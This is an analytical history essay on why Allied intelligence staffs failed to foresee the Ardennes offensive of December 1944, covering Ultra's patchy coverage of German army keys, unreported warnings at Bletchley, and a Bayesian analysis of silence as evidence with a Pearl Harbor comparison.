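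The Allies could not easily dismiss Oshima as a source. In the summer of 1944 Marshall had called his messages "our main basis of information regarding Hitler's intentions in Europe". In November Oshima asked Ribbentrop whether a war of attrition would be wiser, and Ribbentrop answered "Absolutely not!" Oshima added his own guess, which proved nearly right, that the chance to attack might come once the Germans had beaten off the current Allied offensive.

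Barth thinks many officers took Ribbentrop's words as an attempt to calm an ally, though he notes that few of them mention the report at all. It cannot have helped that Hitler had spoken of the beginning of November and the month passed without an attack. British eavesdroppers had also recorded captured German generals talking of an attack in the west with 46 divisions, again in November. They reported this to London on the 28th, and it went on to SHAEF when the month was almost over. Two independent sources therefore indicated that Hitler planned a great offensive, but both gave the wrong month.

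The two accounts disagree on the date of the SS radio silence. Van Doren gives 10 December, names the Luftwaffe command that sent the message, and cites the page in Bennett's book. Beevor gives 1 December and names no message. He dates the cancellation of courses for Nazi political officers to the same day, so one date may have been applied to both events by mistake. The table uses 10 December, the better-documented date, which reduces the warning from fifteen days to six.

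### Why the staffs chose the defensive reading

Williams, Montgomery's intelligence chief, believed that Rundstedt was directing the German army, and Bradley later wrote that this belief was "universally held in the Allied high command". Hitler had dismissed Rundstedt in July and then brought him back. Barth considers the reinstatement one of the campaign's major deceptions, although Hitler had done it for other reasons. The Allied staffs expected Rundstedt, a cautious professional, to hold his tanks back during an Allied offensive and strike when the attackers were overextended. They therefore assumed that the Sixth Panzer Army was being kept for this counterattack, and took each new report about it as confirmation.

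The signals Van Doren lists contradict Barth's claim that Ultra did not show the Allies that this reserve belonged to Hitler and not to his field marshals. By 22 October decrypts had placed the Sixth Panzer Army under the armed forces high command, which was Hitler's own headquarters, and had shown that Hitler personally ordered its refit. Bennett thought this unequivocal proof of Hitler's control. A month later Oshima reported that Hitler had recovered his health and was busy with operational planning. Neither fact proved that Hitler would attack. But Williams had said in effect that his forecast depended on who was in charge, and the decrypts showed that Hitler was. This is the best single argument for Bennett's view.

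Fuel was the next reason. Luftwaffe units reported shortages almost every day, and their messages described cuts in flying hours. The Allies inferred that the whole air force was as short of fuel as its squadrons, much as they had misread the army's orders to save petrol. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which advised the British chiefs of staff, thought Germany's "crippling shortage of oil" remained its greatest weakness.

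HistoryNet calls the belief that Ultra gave no warning a legend. It argues that decrypts about fuel and ammunition moving into the region behind the Ardennes could only mean major operations there, since the Germans were so short of both. The argument is good if the decrypts were that clear, but HistoryNet identifies none of them. The only item about fuel in Van Doren's chronology is a request of 8 November from a Luftwaffe command in Holland, far from the Ardennes, for a special allocation for arriving fighters because of "the special contingency known to you".

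The staffs also expected to attack again, and saw German moves as responses to their own plans. The best evidence is the summary of 21 November from Bradley's own headquarters, the 12th Army Group. The staff observed that the Sixth Panzer Army, with perhaps 500 tanks, had not yet struck, and thought the enemy was "holding his punch". If German infantry and local reserves could contain the American offensive without the panzer army, they wrote, the Germans would be "in a position to launch a major counter offensive". They expected it near Aachen and thought the Germans were unlikely to move the army elsewhere.

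On 2 December the same staff reported that the Germans had held the Ninth and First Armies without using any of the four SS panzer divisions. This was the condition the staff had set eleven days earlier. They now described it as "a continued reluctance to commit" the Sixth Panzer Army. They also remarked that reinforcements seemed to be going farther south.

The Germans had encouraged this reading. According to Barth, movement orders began with the words "in preparation for the anticipated enemy offensive", and Hitler chose the operation's cover name, *Wacht am Rhein* (Watch on the Rhine), because it sounded defensive.

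Allied staffs did not have to read the German build-up as defensive. RealClearHistory's *Bulge Was an Abysmal Allied Intel Failure* (2017) names one exception, Colonel Oscar Koch, the Third Army's G-2, whom the build-up did not deceive. Even his headquarters wavered. On 10 December it expected a spoiling attack, but by the 13th its daily summary included a statement that the Germans would keep the Sixth Panzer Army back to counter-attack the next Allied offensive.

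### Bradley's contest with Montgomery

Van Doren thinks the main cause was Bradley's quarrel with Montgomery, who wanted to command a single thrust into Germany. Bradley had hoped his own offensive of 16 November would reach the Rhine in about thirty days. In five weeks his armies suffered 64,000 casualties and another 12,000 cases of trench foot, and they stopped far short of the river.

Montgomery used the failure to press his case. He met Eisenhower on 28 November and then set out his criticisms in a letter, which Eisenhower took to Bradley on 1 December. At a conference in Maastricht on 7 December, Eisenhower gave Montgomery the main effort in the next offensive, with an American army to reinforce him. Bradley later wrote that the future of the war "and perhaps my professional future" had been at stake.

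Van Doren argues that winning this contest became an objective of 12th Army Group and distorted how Bradley and his staff understood the Germans. They had reason to present the November offensive as some kind of success. Their summary of 12 December did so by claiming that attrition was "steadily sapping the strength of the German forces". Two days later Bradley dismissed a warning from SHAEF's intelligence chief.

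Montgomery stood to gain from any sign that Bradley's offensive had failed and left the Germans strong enough to hit back. If the quarrel had decided how staffs read the evidence, Williams, at Montgomery's headquarters, should have been the first to see the danger. Instead he wrote in mid-December that the enemy "cannot stage a major offensive operation". Military History Visualized's *Why were the Allies surprised?*, which draws on the German official history, adds that on the eve of the attack Montgomery asked Eisenhower for leave to spend Christmas in England. Montgomery also reported that nothing was happening on his front or on the American front to his right.

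The dates do not fit well either. The staffs had agreed by 20 November that the Sixth Panzer Army was there to defend the Roer. Montgomery had written scathing letters earlier that month, but to Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, not to Bradley. The letter that angered Eisenhower and Bradley came ten days after the staffs had made up their minds. The rivalry was older than that and could have had some influence throughout the autumn, but its worst phase came too late to have produced the staffs' judgement.

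Bradley was also less indifferent to the Ardennes than this theory requires. By Van Doren's own chronology, Bradley asked Eisenhower on 10 December for a newly arrived armoured division to put there, but Eisenhower sent it to the army group farther south. Patton, who needed Bradley to win the argument over strategy, had written in his diary on 24 November that the First Army was making "a terrible mistake" by leaving VIII Corps static. The quarrel may help to explain why Bradley did so little with the warnings that reached him in December, but it does not explain well why so many staffs on both sides had read the decrypts as they did.

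### Hindsight, delay and Hinsley's verdict

Bennett and Van Doren both chose their signals knowing that the Germans had attacked. The commands received 40 to 50 signals a day about the western front, or between 3,000 and 3,800 from the beginning of October to the eve of the attack. Van Doren's list, which he titled as a survey of decrypts that contradict a German defensive intention, has 29 entries, some of them covering many messages. A fair test would also need the messages that fitted a defence, which neither he nor Bennett listed.

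Pogue had met the same problem with Dickson of the First Army. After the war, Dickson brought him charts of air targets to prove that he had spotted the German supply build-up. Pogue pointed out that the charts showed nearly as many first-priority targets in the north, where no attack came.

The former GCHQ historian siginthistorian severely criticises Bennett, pointing out that he had only Hut 3's signals to work from, both in 1944 and when he wrote the book, and had no experience of weighing several kinds of intelligence together. Bennett himself conceded that there was no record of what Hut 3 had thought about the evidence for an offensive, or of whether it had a collective opinion. He therefore could not show that the people who knew the signals best had seen the attack coming.

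An earlier list of indications, *Report on indications of German December 1944 counter-offensive in Ardennes*, is in the National Archives. The head of the Secret Intelligence Service submitted this compilation from Ultra to the Director of Military Intelligence on 28 December 1944. Beevor quotes an inquiry, probably this one, which found that preparations to bring most of the Luftwaffe to western airfields had been under way since the last week of October. The case for missed warnings therefore predates Bennett's retirement, but this report was also written in hindsight, twelve days after the attack.

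Delays in decryption and distribution made some of the warnings less useful. The Germans described the whole refitting programme in a message of 5 October, which the Allies decrypted on the 20th. Oshima spoke with Ribbentrop on 15 November, and the Allies distributed a summary on the 20th and the full text on the 23rd. Van Doren gives the dates of both sending and decryption for only one of the German messages, so his chronology does not establish how much time the commands had to act on the rest. A fortnight's delay hardly mattered when divisions spent two months refitting, but a delay of a few days could use up most of the warning in the December messages.

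Some information never left Bletchley. Neil Webster, who worked there on traffic analysis, recalled a decrypt of December 1944 that set up a new radio network for the German armoured divisions, some of them from the Russian front, and ordered them to keep silent except for brief calls. Officers of his unit discussed telling Hut 3 that this looked like preparation for a counter-offensive, but decided against it because they would look silly if they were wrong. Webster wrote this some forty years later, and siginthistorian warns against taking such memories at face value. The unit's history, written in 1945, says army decrypts gave no indication of the offensive.

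Nobody has shown that a careful reader of Ultra could have forecast an attack through the Ardennes on 16 December, and the objection from hindsight defeats any such claim. Bennett's published claim was more modest. He thought the signals gave reason to doubt that the Germans would stay quiet, and to remind commanders constantly of the risk. Hindsight is a much weaker objection to this claim, because 12th Army Group had itself written down in November the circumstances that would allow a major German offensive.

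Hinsley reached a similar but milder judgement in the official history of British intelligence. As siginthistorian summarizes it, he allowed that the staffs had little material from sources other than Ultra, that they received some decrypts days late, and that Bletchley did not circulate one report he considered important. He still concluded that the Allies should have done better. In his 1992 lecture he passed the same judgement on the defeat at Arnhem in September.

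His point about other sources is hard to reconcile with what Pogue found in the G-2 reports, but it is right about air reconnaissance. Barth counts 71 missions by one American reconnaissance group between 10 and 15 December, only three of which covered the Eifel. Ground units had repeatedly asked for more flights there, but air officers had given the requests a low priority. The decrypts about Malmedy, Houffalize and the Meuse bridges were a reason to raise that priority.

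## How much German traffic was being read, and who knew

Bradley and Pogue believed that Ultra fell silent before the Ardennes offensive, and the belief is still current. Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, repeats Deutsch's claim that Hitler's radio ban "cancelled out" Ultra. Bennett pointed out that Hut 3 kept sending signals about the western front to the commands every day. Both claims can be true, because the Allies read some German networks almost daily and others hardly at all.

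The best evidence comes from the *Sixta History*, which Bletchley's traffic analysts wrote in the summer of 1945. Their section, Sixta, studied German radio networks and supported Hut 6, which broke the Enigma keys of the German army and air force. siginthistorian, who managed the history's release for GCHQ, published its passage on the Ardennes in August 2025.

### The main army key in the west

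Hut 6 named army keys after birds, using poultry for the western front. *The History of Hut 6*, the section's own account of its work, lists Bantam, Duck and Chicken. Bantam was the main one, and the Sixta analysts recorded that the codebreakers broke it only three times in November 1944. If each break recovered one day's settings, the Allies could read Bantam messages from three days out of thirty. On a single day in June, they had recovered three of the four main army keys. The analysts concluded that before the offensive there was "no indication from Army decodes".

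When a German headquarters reported by telephone instead of radio, the Allies lost both the report and material for breaking the day's key, since the codebreakers worked from guesses at routine messages. *The History of Hut 6* describes the same effect on an SS key called Orange. Concentration camps sent daily returns to Berlin in a simple figure code, which the SS derived from the day's Orange settings, so solving the returns gave Hut 6 part of the key. For nine months the codebreakers broke Orange on about 19 days a month. Early in 1943 the SS moved the returns to landlines, and the average fell to seven days a month.

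More machine time could not make up for missing messages. In November 1944 the standard bombes completed 21,194 jobs, all for Hut 6 and nearly twice the total for May, according to the statistical volume of *The History of Hut 6*. That autumn the Germans also introduced a device that stopped the codebreakers from exploiting operators' lazy choices of settings, and breaks of Orange collapsed. Bantam may have suffered too, although the Sixta analysts mentioned only the lack of traffic.

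Even if the Allies had been able to read all Bantam traffic, they might not have found a plan in it. Hitler's few planners sent their orders by officer courier, and the army used separate versions of some keys for secret and top secret messages. But the Allies would probably have learned more from ordinary army traffic about where divisions were going and what they were collecting.

### What the other networks supplied

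Hut 6 broke 170 differently named keys between the start of the war and the end of 1944, so commanders could receive a great deal of genuine German traffic and still miss most of the army's. The table sorts the known warnings by the network that carried them, or by the kind of traffic each network was likely to supply.

| Network | What the Allies read | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Air force | Messages from western units almost every day, including the fighter assembly and the requests for reconnaissance | Why the army wanted the aircraft |
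| Railways | Messages that gave away troop trains and the Sixth Panzer Army's move across the Rhine | What the troops would do on arrival |
| SS | Quince, a supply and administrative key, almost every day | Operational orders of the first importance |
| Army | Bantam, on three occasions in November | Almost everything about the army's plans |
| Japanese diplomatic | Oshima's conversations with Hitler and Ribbentrop, four to eight days afterwards | The place, and a correct date |

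The decrypts revealed the army's intentions mainly when it needed help from somebody else. They show Model's Army Group B asking for fighters to cover its trains and for photographs of the Meuse bridges, presumably because it had to send these requests to the air force, whose messages Bletchley found easier to read. The refitting of the SS panzer divisions was the sort of subject that Quince messages covered. An intelligence officer who received all this could follow the build-up in some detail without seeing a German statement of its purpose.

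This largely reconciles Bennett with Bradley. Bennett was right that Ultra had not dried up and that its warnings deserved more attention, and Bradley was right about the source that mattered most for a ground attack. But Bradley was wrong to imply that German landlines and radio discipline hid everything.

Coverage could also change overnight. The German air force's radio listening service used a key that Hut 6 called Mustard, and its messages showed the Allies what the Germans had learned from Allied radio. On 1 December the Germans gave the western stations a separate Mustard key, with a rewired component that made it unbreakable. The loss was partial because the service sent some of its western messages in other keys. A commander would have seen only fewer such reports, which could equally have meant that the Germans were hearing less.

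### Silences and new networks

Traffic analysts could watch the networks even when they could not read the messages. The most common kind of network, which they called a star, had one control station and two or more outstations, and usually corresponded to a headquarters and the units under it.

German radio activity in the west was very low in October and November, and the analysts took this to be deliberate policy at Rundstedt's headquarters. On 13 October the Germans ordered a wireless silence in the area of Army Group G, in the south, while the Fifth Panzer Army transferred. On 9 November they ordered another for certain static units, though it may have covered every forward radio link in the west. The forward network had been almost inactive since the 6th. It passed one message on the 9th and stayed quiet into December. Two of Army Group B's main stars also went off the air, the supply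 star after 7 November and an operational star after the 10th.

Some of the radio networks then came back on the air. The operational star resumed around mid-November, and the Sixth Panzer Army appeared with a new star on 28 November. By the end of the month the supply star was working again, along with two more operational stars, one of which analysts first identified on 1 December. The front line was nearly silent, but the links back from army headquarters were rather busier than usual.

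In 1945, the analysts assumed that Army Group B had been testing a new radio plan for the offensive. But according to Cole's history, the Germans deliberately increased radio traffic around Cologne to draw attention to the Sixth Panzer Army, so that army's new star may have been part of the deception. A report of the star in early December would probably have reinforced the belief that the army was waiting to defend the Roer.

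The silences were also ambiguous. The analysts had connected a day's silence with a formation's move twice that autumn, so another silence could easily mean another move. They claimed only that the low activity and ordered silences were "to some extent" a sign that the Germans wanted to conceal their plans. siginthistorian doubts that Hinsley's team would have made more of it and thinks they would very likely have treated it as noise.

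Traffic analysis could be more precise than this, given enough transmissions. *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, an article from the NSA's journal, quotes a report by the US Third Army's radio intelligence staff. During one fortnight of the campaign, the staff used operating habits and direction finding to track the 11th Panzer Division when ground contact was often inconclusive. At about the same time, they detected parts of another armoured division near Bitburg, in the Eifel, farther behind the lines than ground sources could reach. Although GCHQ normally destroyed traffic logs after a few months, after the war it kept a large batch from Jaguar, a western air force key, to study how German traffic had changed before the offensive.

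### The warning Webster remembered

Neil Webster's story of the unreported armoured network comes from his memoir, *Cribs for Victory*. He had helped write the *Sixta History*, and during the war he worked in Sixta's fusion centre, which combined decrypts with traffic analysis before passing them to Hut 3. In his account, a German message of December 1944 set up a new star for all the armoured divisions and ordered the stations to keep almost silent, and the officers of his unit met and decided not to tell Hut 3. He wrote that British intercept stations listened on the announced frequency and heard the announced callsigns and a little keying.

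Webster had favoured telling Hut 3. He still felt bad about the decision when he wrote his book, finished by 1984 and published in 2011, in which he said that it "cost lives."

The *Sixta History*'s passage on the offensive mentions neither the message nor the meeting. This is only weak evidence against Webster's memory, since the history was a technical guide for future analysts and had little reason to record an embarrassing meeting. The two accounts also don't flatly contradict each other, because the analysts based their statement about army decrypts on the November figures for Bantam, whereas Webster's message came in December and could have used another key. It may have concerned the Sixth Panzer Army star that appeared on 28 November, or the SS radio silence that the Allies learned about in December, but siginthistorian does not match it to any surviving decrypt.

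Peter Calvocoressi, who headed Hut 3's air section, gave two versions of what happened next. He told Webster privately not to feel too bad, because Hut 3 already suspected something from the increase in railway traffic and other signs. He said Hut 3 had kept its suspicions to itself because drawing broad conclusions was SHAEF's job. In his book *Top Secret Ultra*, Calvocoressi used the new network as an example of valuable radio intelligence, as if somebody had passed the news on in time.

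Webster rejected the published version. He argued that if he or his colleagues had told anyone, the news would have alerted the staff of Frederick Winterbotham, who had organized the delivery of Ultra to the commands, but Winterbotham wrote that no evidence of the offensive had come from Bletchley or anywhere else. This is a poor argument because Winterbotham was wrong. Decrypts about fighters, trains and reconnaissance had reached the commands. Webster's own memory of staying silent is better evidence. Calvocoressi's private version also lacks written support, since Bennett found nothing to show what Hut 3 had thought.

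siginthistorian is sceptical of Webster's regret. Neither the service ministries nor the commands particularly welcomed interpretation from Bletchley, and traffic analysts were "at the bottom of the pile". A call to Hut 3 might have gone no further. Even so, Webster's story and Calvocoressi's private version agree that people at Bletchley had suspicions and did not send them on.

Van Doren quotes a similar story from Jay Von Werlhof, an American traffic analyst in the 114th Signal Radio Intelligence Company, which covered the front of V Corps. He wrote in 2003 that between 9 and 14 December his platoon identified several units of the Sixth Panzer Army and took bearings on eight German divisions between Monschau and Manderfeld, in the northern part of the Ardennes front. The platoon's lieutenant refused to forward the consolidated report and map of 11 December because they contradicted higher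 headquarters, which he trusted. Headquarters listed only four divisions on the whole front from Monschau south to Echternach, and placed some of the identified units on the Eastern Front, in rest areas or among those already destroyed.

The NSA article confirms that Von Werlhof and the lieutenant were in the platoon, and adds that the platoon's analysts telephoned the G-2 of 12th Army Group every two hours. Some of their findings must therefore have reached headquarters, and Von Werlhof says that the daily reports showed growing activity. His eight bearings are hard to reconcile with a blackout that exempted only units already in the line. But if his account is broadly right, it shows how the picture at headquarters, which Ultra had helped to shape, could lead a junior officer to discard radio evidence that contradicted it.

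### Why nobody reported the gap

Hut 6 knew exactly how often it broke each key. It entered the breaks in key books as it made them, and its history contains a graph of weekly totals with separate figures for the air force, the army, the SS and the railways. Sixta knew which networks had gone quiet, and Hut 3 could see which decrypts were reaching it. Yet the *Sixta History* advised that the staffs who interpreted decrypts for the commands should know of "any gaps in W/T [wireless telegraphy] activity or cryptographic success". Bletchley was probably not keeping them properly informed in 1944, since the advice would otherwise hardly have been needed.

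siginthistorian hears some "Not me, guv" in the advice, because it moved responsibility to people higher up. The analysts were certainly writing with hindsight. But the figure for Bantam did not depend on hindsight, and somebody could have sent it to SHAEF on any day in November.

Hut 3's rule of annotating messages and leaving estimates to others helps explain why nobody did. Bennett described the job as "to elucidate each item". The rule made sense because Hut 3 saw only decrypts, while a command could also draw on prisoners, patrols and photographs. It also protected Hut 3, which, as Bennett acknowledged, could hardly make large mistakes if it issued no forecasts.

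But Bennett allowed one exception, that Hut 3 could suggest an interpretation when the reason came from its "specialized technical knowledge". Knowing which keys it could read was this kind of knowledge, and no field headquarters could work it out from other sources. A short weekly note on army coverage would therefore not have broken the rule against forecasting, but nobody seems to have had the job of writing one. Hut 6 generally relied on outside gradings of the keys' intelligence value instead of judging it itself, and Hut 3 dealt with the messages that arrived.

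Secrecy made it harder for anyone to notice the omission. siginthistorian, writing about Bletchley in general, calls thoughtless use of "need-to-know" a "pernicious drag" because it stops each group of analysts from understanding what the previous group's material means. Snobbery added to the problem, since cryptanalysts ranked above traffic analysts. By 1983 even Bennett had forgotten that the two main jobs of traffic analysis were to help find the day's keys and to direct the intercept stations.

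The barrier also existed at the field commands. According to the NSA synthesis, the Ultra representatives often recommended that the chief of signals intelligence at a headquarters be cleared for Ultra, which suggests that some were not. An uncleared chief might know that a German network had closed without knowing that the decrypts from it had stopped too. The representatives had trained at Bletchley, but they could not have learned there how many times Hut 6 would break Bantam in November.

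At least one headquarters may have noticed the change. Sibert mentioned lost information to Pogue after the war, and if he meant army decrypts, his headquarters had noticed the effect, though there is no record that he raised it before the attack. Even a headquarters that noticed fewer army messages arriving could not have told from that alone whether the Germans had less to say, were using the telephone, or were transmitting in a key that Bletchley could not break.

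### What Bradley's staff had learned in the Peel Marshes

The 12th Army Group annex of 17 November, on the surprise attack of 27 October in the Peel Marshes, is the strongest evidence that the staffs understood the danger. Two of Germany's best mobile divisions, the 9th Panzer and the 15th Panzer Grenadier, had advanced five miles in two days on a ten-mile front, through swampy country crossed by canals where nobody would have expected mechanized troops. The staff noted that no source had detected the divisions gathering, and warned that such a force could use morning fog to attack with less than half an hour's notice. They also asked units to pass every scrap of information quickly to the next headquarters up.

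At least one source may have picked up signs of the attack. The National Archives' *West Europe*, a catalogue entry dated 25 October for a file of decrypts shown to Churchill, records that Army Group B was seeking air support on the 24th for a "limited attack". The title names no place, but the request came three days before the Germans struck, so the Peel Marshes were a likely target. If so, Ultra had caught the plan through another request to the air force. The marshes lay on Montgomery's front, and Bradley's staff may never have received the signal or connected it with the attack.

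The staff attributed the surprise to long nights and poor conditions for air observation and photography, which any officer could have noticed. They could not have discussed Ultra in a report that went to people without clearance. But a cleared officer who took the annex to mean that bad weather had blinded the Allies would still not have learned that Hut 6 broke the main army key only three times that month.

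## What silence from a reliable source is worth as evidence

A staff officer in December 1944 could see that Ultra had produced no German attack order, but he didn't know how likely Ultra was to produce such an order if one existed, so he could conclude very little. The value of a missing report as evidence depends on the source's coverage, which is much harder to learn from experience than its accuracy.

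### What a good record teaches

To estimate Ultra's coverage, a staff would have had to list events and count how many Ultra had reported. Most of the events Ultra missed would never have made the list. If a German division moved and no decrypt mentioned it, the staff might never learn of the move, and Ultra's reputation would not suffer.

A large attack cannot stay hidden, so any that a source missed can be counted, but large attacks were rare. A hypothetical source that catches 90 per cent of attacks would give warning of four out of four about 66 per cent of the time, and one that catches 70 per cent would do so 24 per cent of the time. Four successes are therefore less than three times as likely from the better source.

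Quiet weeks reassure commanders but do not show what share of attacks their source would catch. Suppose that an attack comes in one week out of ten and that the source never gives a false alarm. It will be silent in every week without an attack, whether it catches 90 per cent of attacks or 20 per cent. A commander who takes every silence to mean safety will be right in 99 per cent of the silent weeks with the first source, and even with the second he will be right in 92 per cent. Allied commanders were in a similar position if, as Deutsch argued, the Germans had very rarely surprised them since 1940.

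*Learning From What You Don't Observe* (Peot and Shachter, 2013) addresses the same problem in computer programs that diagnose illness. It defines a symptom's "reportability" as the chance that a patient who has it will mention it, which is equivalent to coverage. The program can estimate how forthcoming a patient is, raising the estimate with each symptom he reports. A symptom he leaves out lowers the estimate by an amount that depends on how likely he is to have that symptom. Similarly, Ultra's silence could lower an officer's estimate of its coverage only if he already had other reasons to suspect an attack.

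Analysts can measure a source's coverage after the event. At the end of the war, Edwin Layton, the US Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, requested a count of surprise in American carrier raids, which he later described to the Joint Committee of Congress investigating the Pearl Harbor attack. The fleet's analysts listed 72 major raids in which surprise was possible. The Americans achieved complete surprise in 21, partial surprise in 32 and none in 15, and the analysts could not classify the other four. The Japanese were at war and looking for these carriers, but they had full warning of only about a fifth of the raids.

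### Bayes' rule applied to a silence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of an attack A after a silence S:

P(A|S) = P(S|A) × P(A) / [P(S|A) × P(A) + P(S|not A) × P(not A)]

P(A) is the chance of an attack before accounting for the silence. P(S|A) is the chance of silence if an attack is coming, and P(S|not A) is the chance of silence if none is.

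The numbers in this example are invented. A staff puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, and its source is perfectly accurate, in that it never warns of an attack that is not coming. If the source would report 90 per cent of attacks, it will be silent before the other 10 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90), so the silence cuts the chance of an attack to about 1 per cent. If an equally accurate source would report only 20 per cent of attacks, the result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.90), so its silence cuts the chance only to about 8 per cent.

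Now suppose the enemy orders radio silence and traffic analysts notice stations going off the air. This is an observation in itself, not just a missing warning. If the enemy orders radio silence before 60 per cent of his attacks and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, the chance of an attack rises from 10 per cent to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent.

A patrol then reports engines behind the enemy's line. Such a report is five times as likely before an attack as at other times, whether or not the source is silent, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by five in each case.

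| The silence | Chance of it before an attack | Chance of it otherwise | Chance of attack after the silence | Chance after the patrol's report too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning from a source that reports 90% of attacks | 10% | 100% | 1% | 5% |
| No warning from a source that reports 20% of attacks | 80% | 100% | 8% | 31% |
| Ordered radio silence | 60% | 10% | 40% | 77% |

An officer who thinks his source catches 90 per cent of attacks, when it really catches 20 per cent, will put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent after the patrol's report instead of 31. He may dismiss the patrol even if his reasoning is faultless. He would need three independent reports of this strength before he thought an attack likelier than not, and an officer who knew the true coverage would need two. The difference matters even when neither officer expects an attack. If being surprised would do ten times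 as much harm as moving up a reserve, the reserve is worth moving once the chance passes 10 per cent, so after one report only the officer who knew the true coverage would move it.

The staffs whose reports Pogue collated behaved much like the first officer, explaining away one sign after another. But an officer who never saw Ultra would discount the patrol just as heavily as one who trusted Ultra too much, if he thought from the start that the chance of an attack was about 1 per cent. This may be why VIII Corps, which did not receive Ultra, accepted the same comforting explanations as the headquarters that did.

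Reports that conflict with a source's silence are also evidence about how reliable the source is. Suppose an officer thinks it equally likely that his source catches 90 per cent of attacks or 20 per cent. If three independent patrols bring in reports like the first one while the source stays silent, he should become about 84 per cent sure that his source catches only 20 per cent. In Pogue's account, the staffs instead used their confidence in Ultra to dismiss what patrols and prisoners reported.

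If a report would raise the probability of something, its absence must lower it, because the original probability is a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the report. Econlib, an economics website, quotes this short proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. The absence may lower the probability very little, however. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that a species never existed. Such an inference is sound when, roughly, the person would have heard by now if the thing were true, a condition philosophers call epistemic coverage.

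If a source had no chance of observing something, its silence is not evidence. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), a paper on robots that look for objects, builds this into its formula. When the robot had no opportunity to see a place, the visit changes none of its estimates, whatever score its detector gave. Likewise, on all the November days when Hut 6 did not break the main German army key in the west, the lack of decrypts from that key was not evidence.

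### When the enemy chooses the silence

In the example, the enemy goes silent before 60 per cent of his attacks and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, but he can change these habits at any time. If he also went silent half the time when he planned no attack, a silence would raise the chance of an attack from 10 to only about 12 per cent. German silences that autumn had sometimes accompanied only the transfer of a formation, so analysts who noticed another silence could conclude little from it. Peot and Shachter's method requires that the patient not lie to the doctor or play games. *Rule-State Inference (RSI)* (2026), a paper on monitoring compliance with rules, treats missing data as uninformative but notes that this fails "when absence is strategic".

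An enemy also works hardest to hide the attacks he most wants to be a surprise. A staff that estimated Ultra's coverage from past German attacks would have averaged armies on the move, which had to use radio, with armies that could use their own landlines. That average would have been too high for the Ardennes, where the Germans had landlines.

Layton told the Joint Committee that, before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, he had had no definite information on most of the Japanese carriers for weeks and had assumed that they were in home waters. This was a reasonable guess, because ships in Japanese ports used low-power radio and landlines, which American stations could not pick up, and Layton knew of earlier silences that he thought identical. He believed that in July 1941, when Japan moved into southern Indochina, the carriers had been silent because they had stayed at home.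 Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked him whether the carriers could be "rounding Diamond Head", the headland beside Honolulu, without his knowing. Layton answered that he hoped somebody would have sighted them before then.

Layton was probably wrong about July. *Catching the Fox Unaware* (Hanyok, 2008) reports that two carriers sailed south towards Formosa that month under radio silence, and that a British station in Hong Kong located them when one sent urgent messages. If Layton did not know this, he was counting a missed carrier movement as a harmless silence, and it made him more confident that the next silence was harmless too.

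The Japanese drew a different lesson from the incident. They feared that a sudden silence would itself alert the Americans, so they covered it with false traffic. Radio operators from the carriers and their escorts went ashore and kept transmitting from naval bases in Japan under the ships' old call signs, so that the Americans would recognize their individual keying styles. On 22 November an American station in the Philippines took a bearing that placed the carrier *Akagi* at the port of Sasebo, when it was actually in a remote bay in the Kurile Islands, preparing to sail.

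Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled the Americans' problem with Bayes' rule. They used American studies written in 1941 to estimate how likely the carriers were to be silent in each part of the Pacific. The estimates were 80 per cent both in home waters and on the open ocean out of range of any target, 50 per cent near Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies, and 20 per cent near the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, where the Americans expected heavy radio traffic. The silence was therefore a reason to doubt that the carriers were near the central Pacific islands, but it could not show whether they were in port or already at sea.

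This model recommended an alert on 2 December, although its estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was still only 2.5 per cent on 6 December. It did so because Blum and Paté-Cornell had assumed that a successful attack would cost 100,000 times as much as an alert. They say they based these costs only on their own sense of history, and they chose them knowing what had happened. But they are right that a warning can be worth acting on at a low probability. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that sorting warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous gives policymakers a false sense of security.

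Layton's testimony contradicts another of the model's assumptions, that the Americans heard nothing from the carriers after 26 November. The summary for 30 November reported *Akagi* in radio contact with several merchant ships, which he took to be tankers. Japanese decoy transmissions would explain the report, but they would also mean that the analysts were not reasoning from complete silence.

### Shared blind spots and unannounced changes

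The patrol's report in the example is such strong evidence because it is independent of the silence. Two sources that miss the same things provide little more evidence than one. Suppose two silent sources would each catch 70 per cent of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, silence from both cuts the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but if they always miss the same attacks, it cuts the chance only to about 3 per cent. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat dependent sources as a single source for this reason.

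Ultra and traffic analysis both depended on German radio, so radio silence weakened both at once. The Allies also had reports from prisoners, patrols and aircraft, but a summary of those reports could not serve as a separate check if an officer had edited it to agree with Ultra. The Americans in the Pacific had even fewer other sources. Hanyok quotes an assessment from the end of November 1941 that estimates of the Japanese fleet's location were "almost totally dependent" on radio intelligence.

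Until 5 November 1941, the Japanese naval headquarters in Tokyo put the call signs of the intended recipients on its messages. After that it used general call signs and listed the real recipients only inside the encrypted text. Layton told the Joint Committee that he had not suspected radio silence partly because, out of thousands of messages, none was addressed to the missing carriers. Under the new procedure, Tokyo could send the carriers a message without their call signs appearing on it, so this absence meant much less than it would have in October. U.S. Navy analysts knew about the change, but nobody seems to have considered how it affected the value of a missing address as evidence.

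The Japanese changed their call signs again on 1 December. The next day's summary reported that none of the over 200 new call signs the analysts had partly identified belonged to a carrier, and cited this as evidence that the carriers were sending little. Layton estimated that 200 was about 6 per cent of the total. If the analysts had been identifying call signs at random, they would have missed all six carriers of the attacking force about 69 per cent of the time, even if the carriers had been transmitting normally. The carriers were in fact sending little, but the absence of their call signs from the 200 was weak evidence of it.

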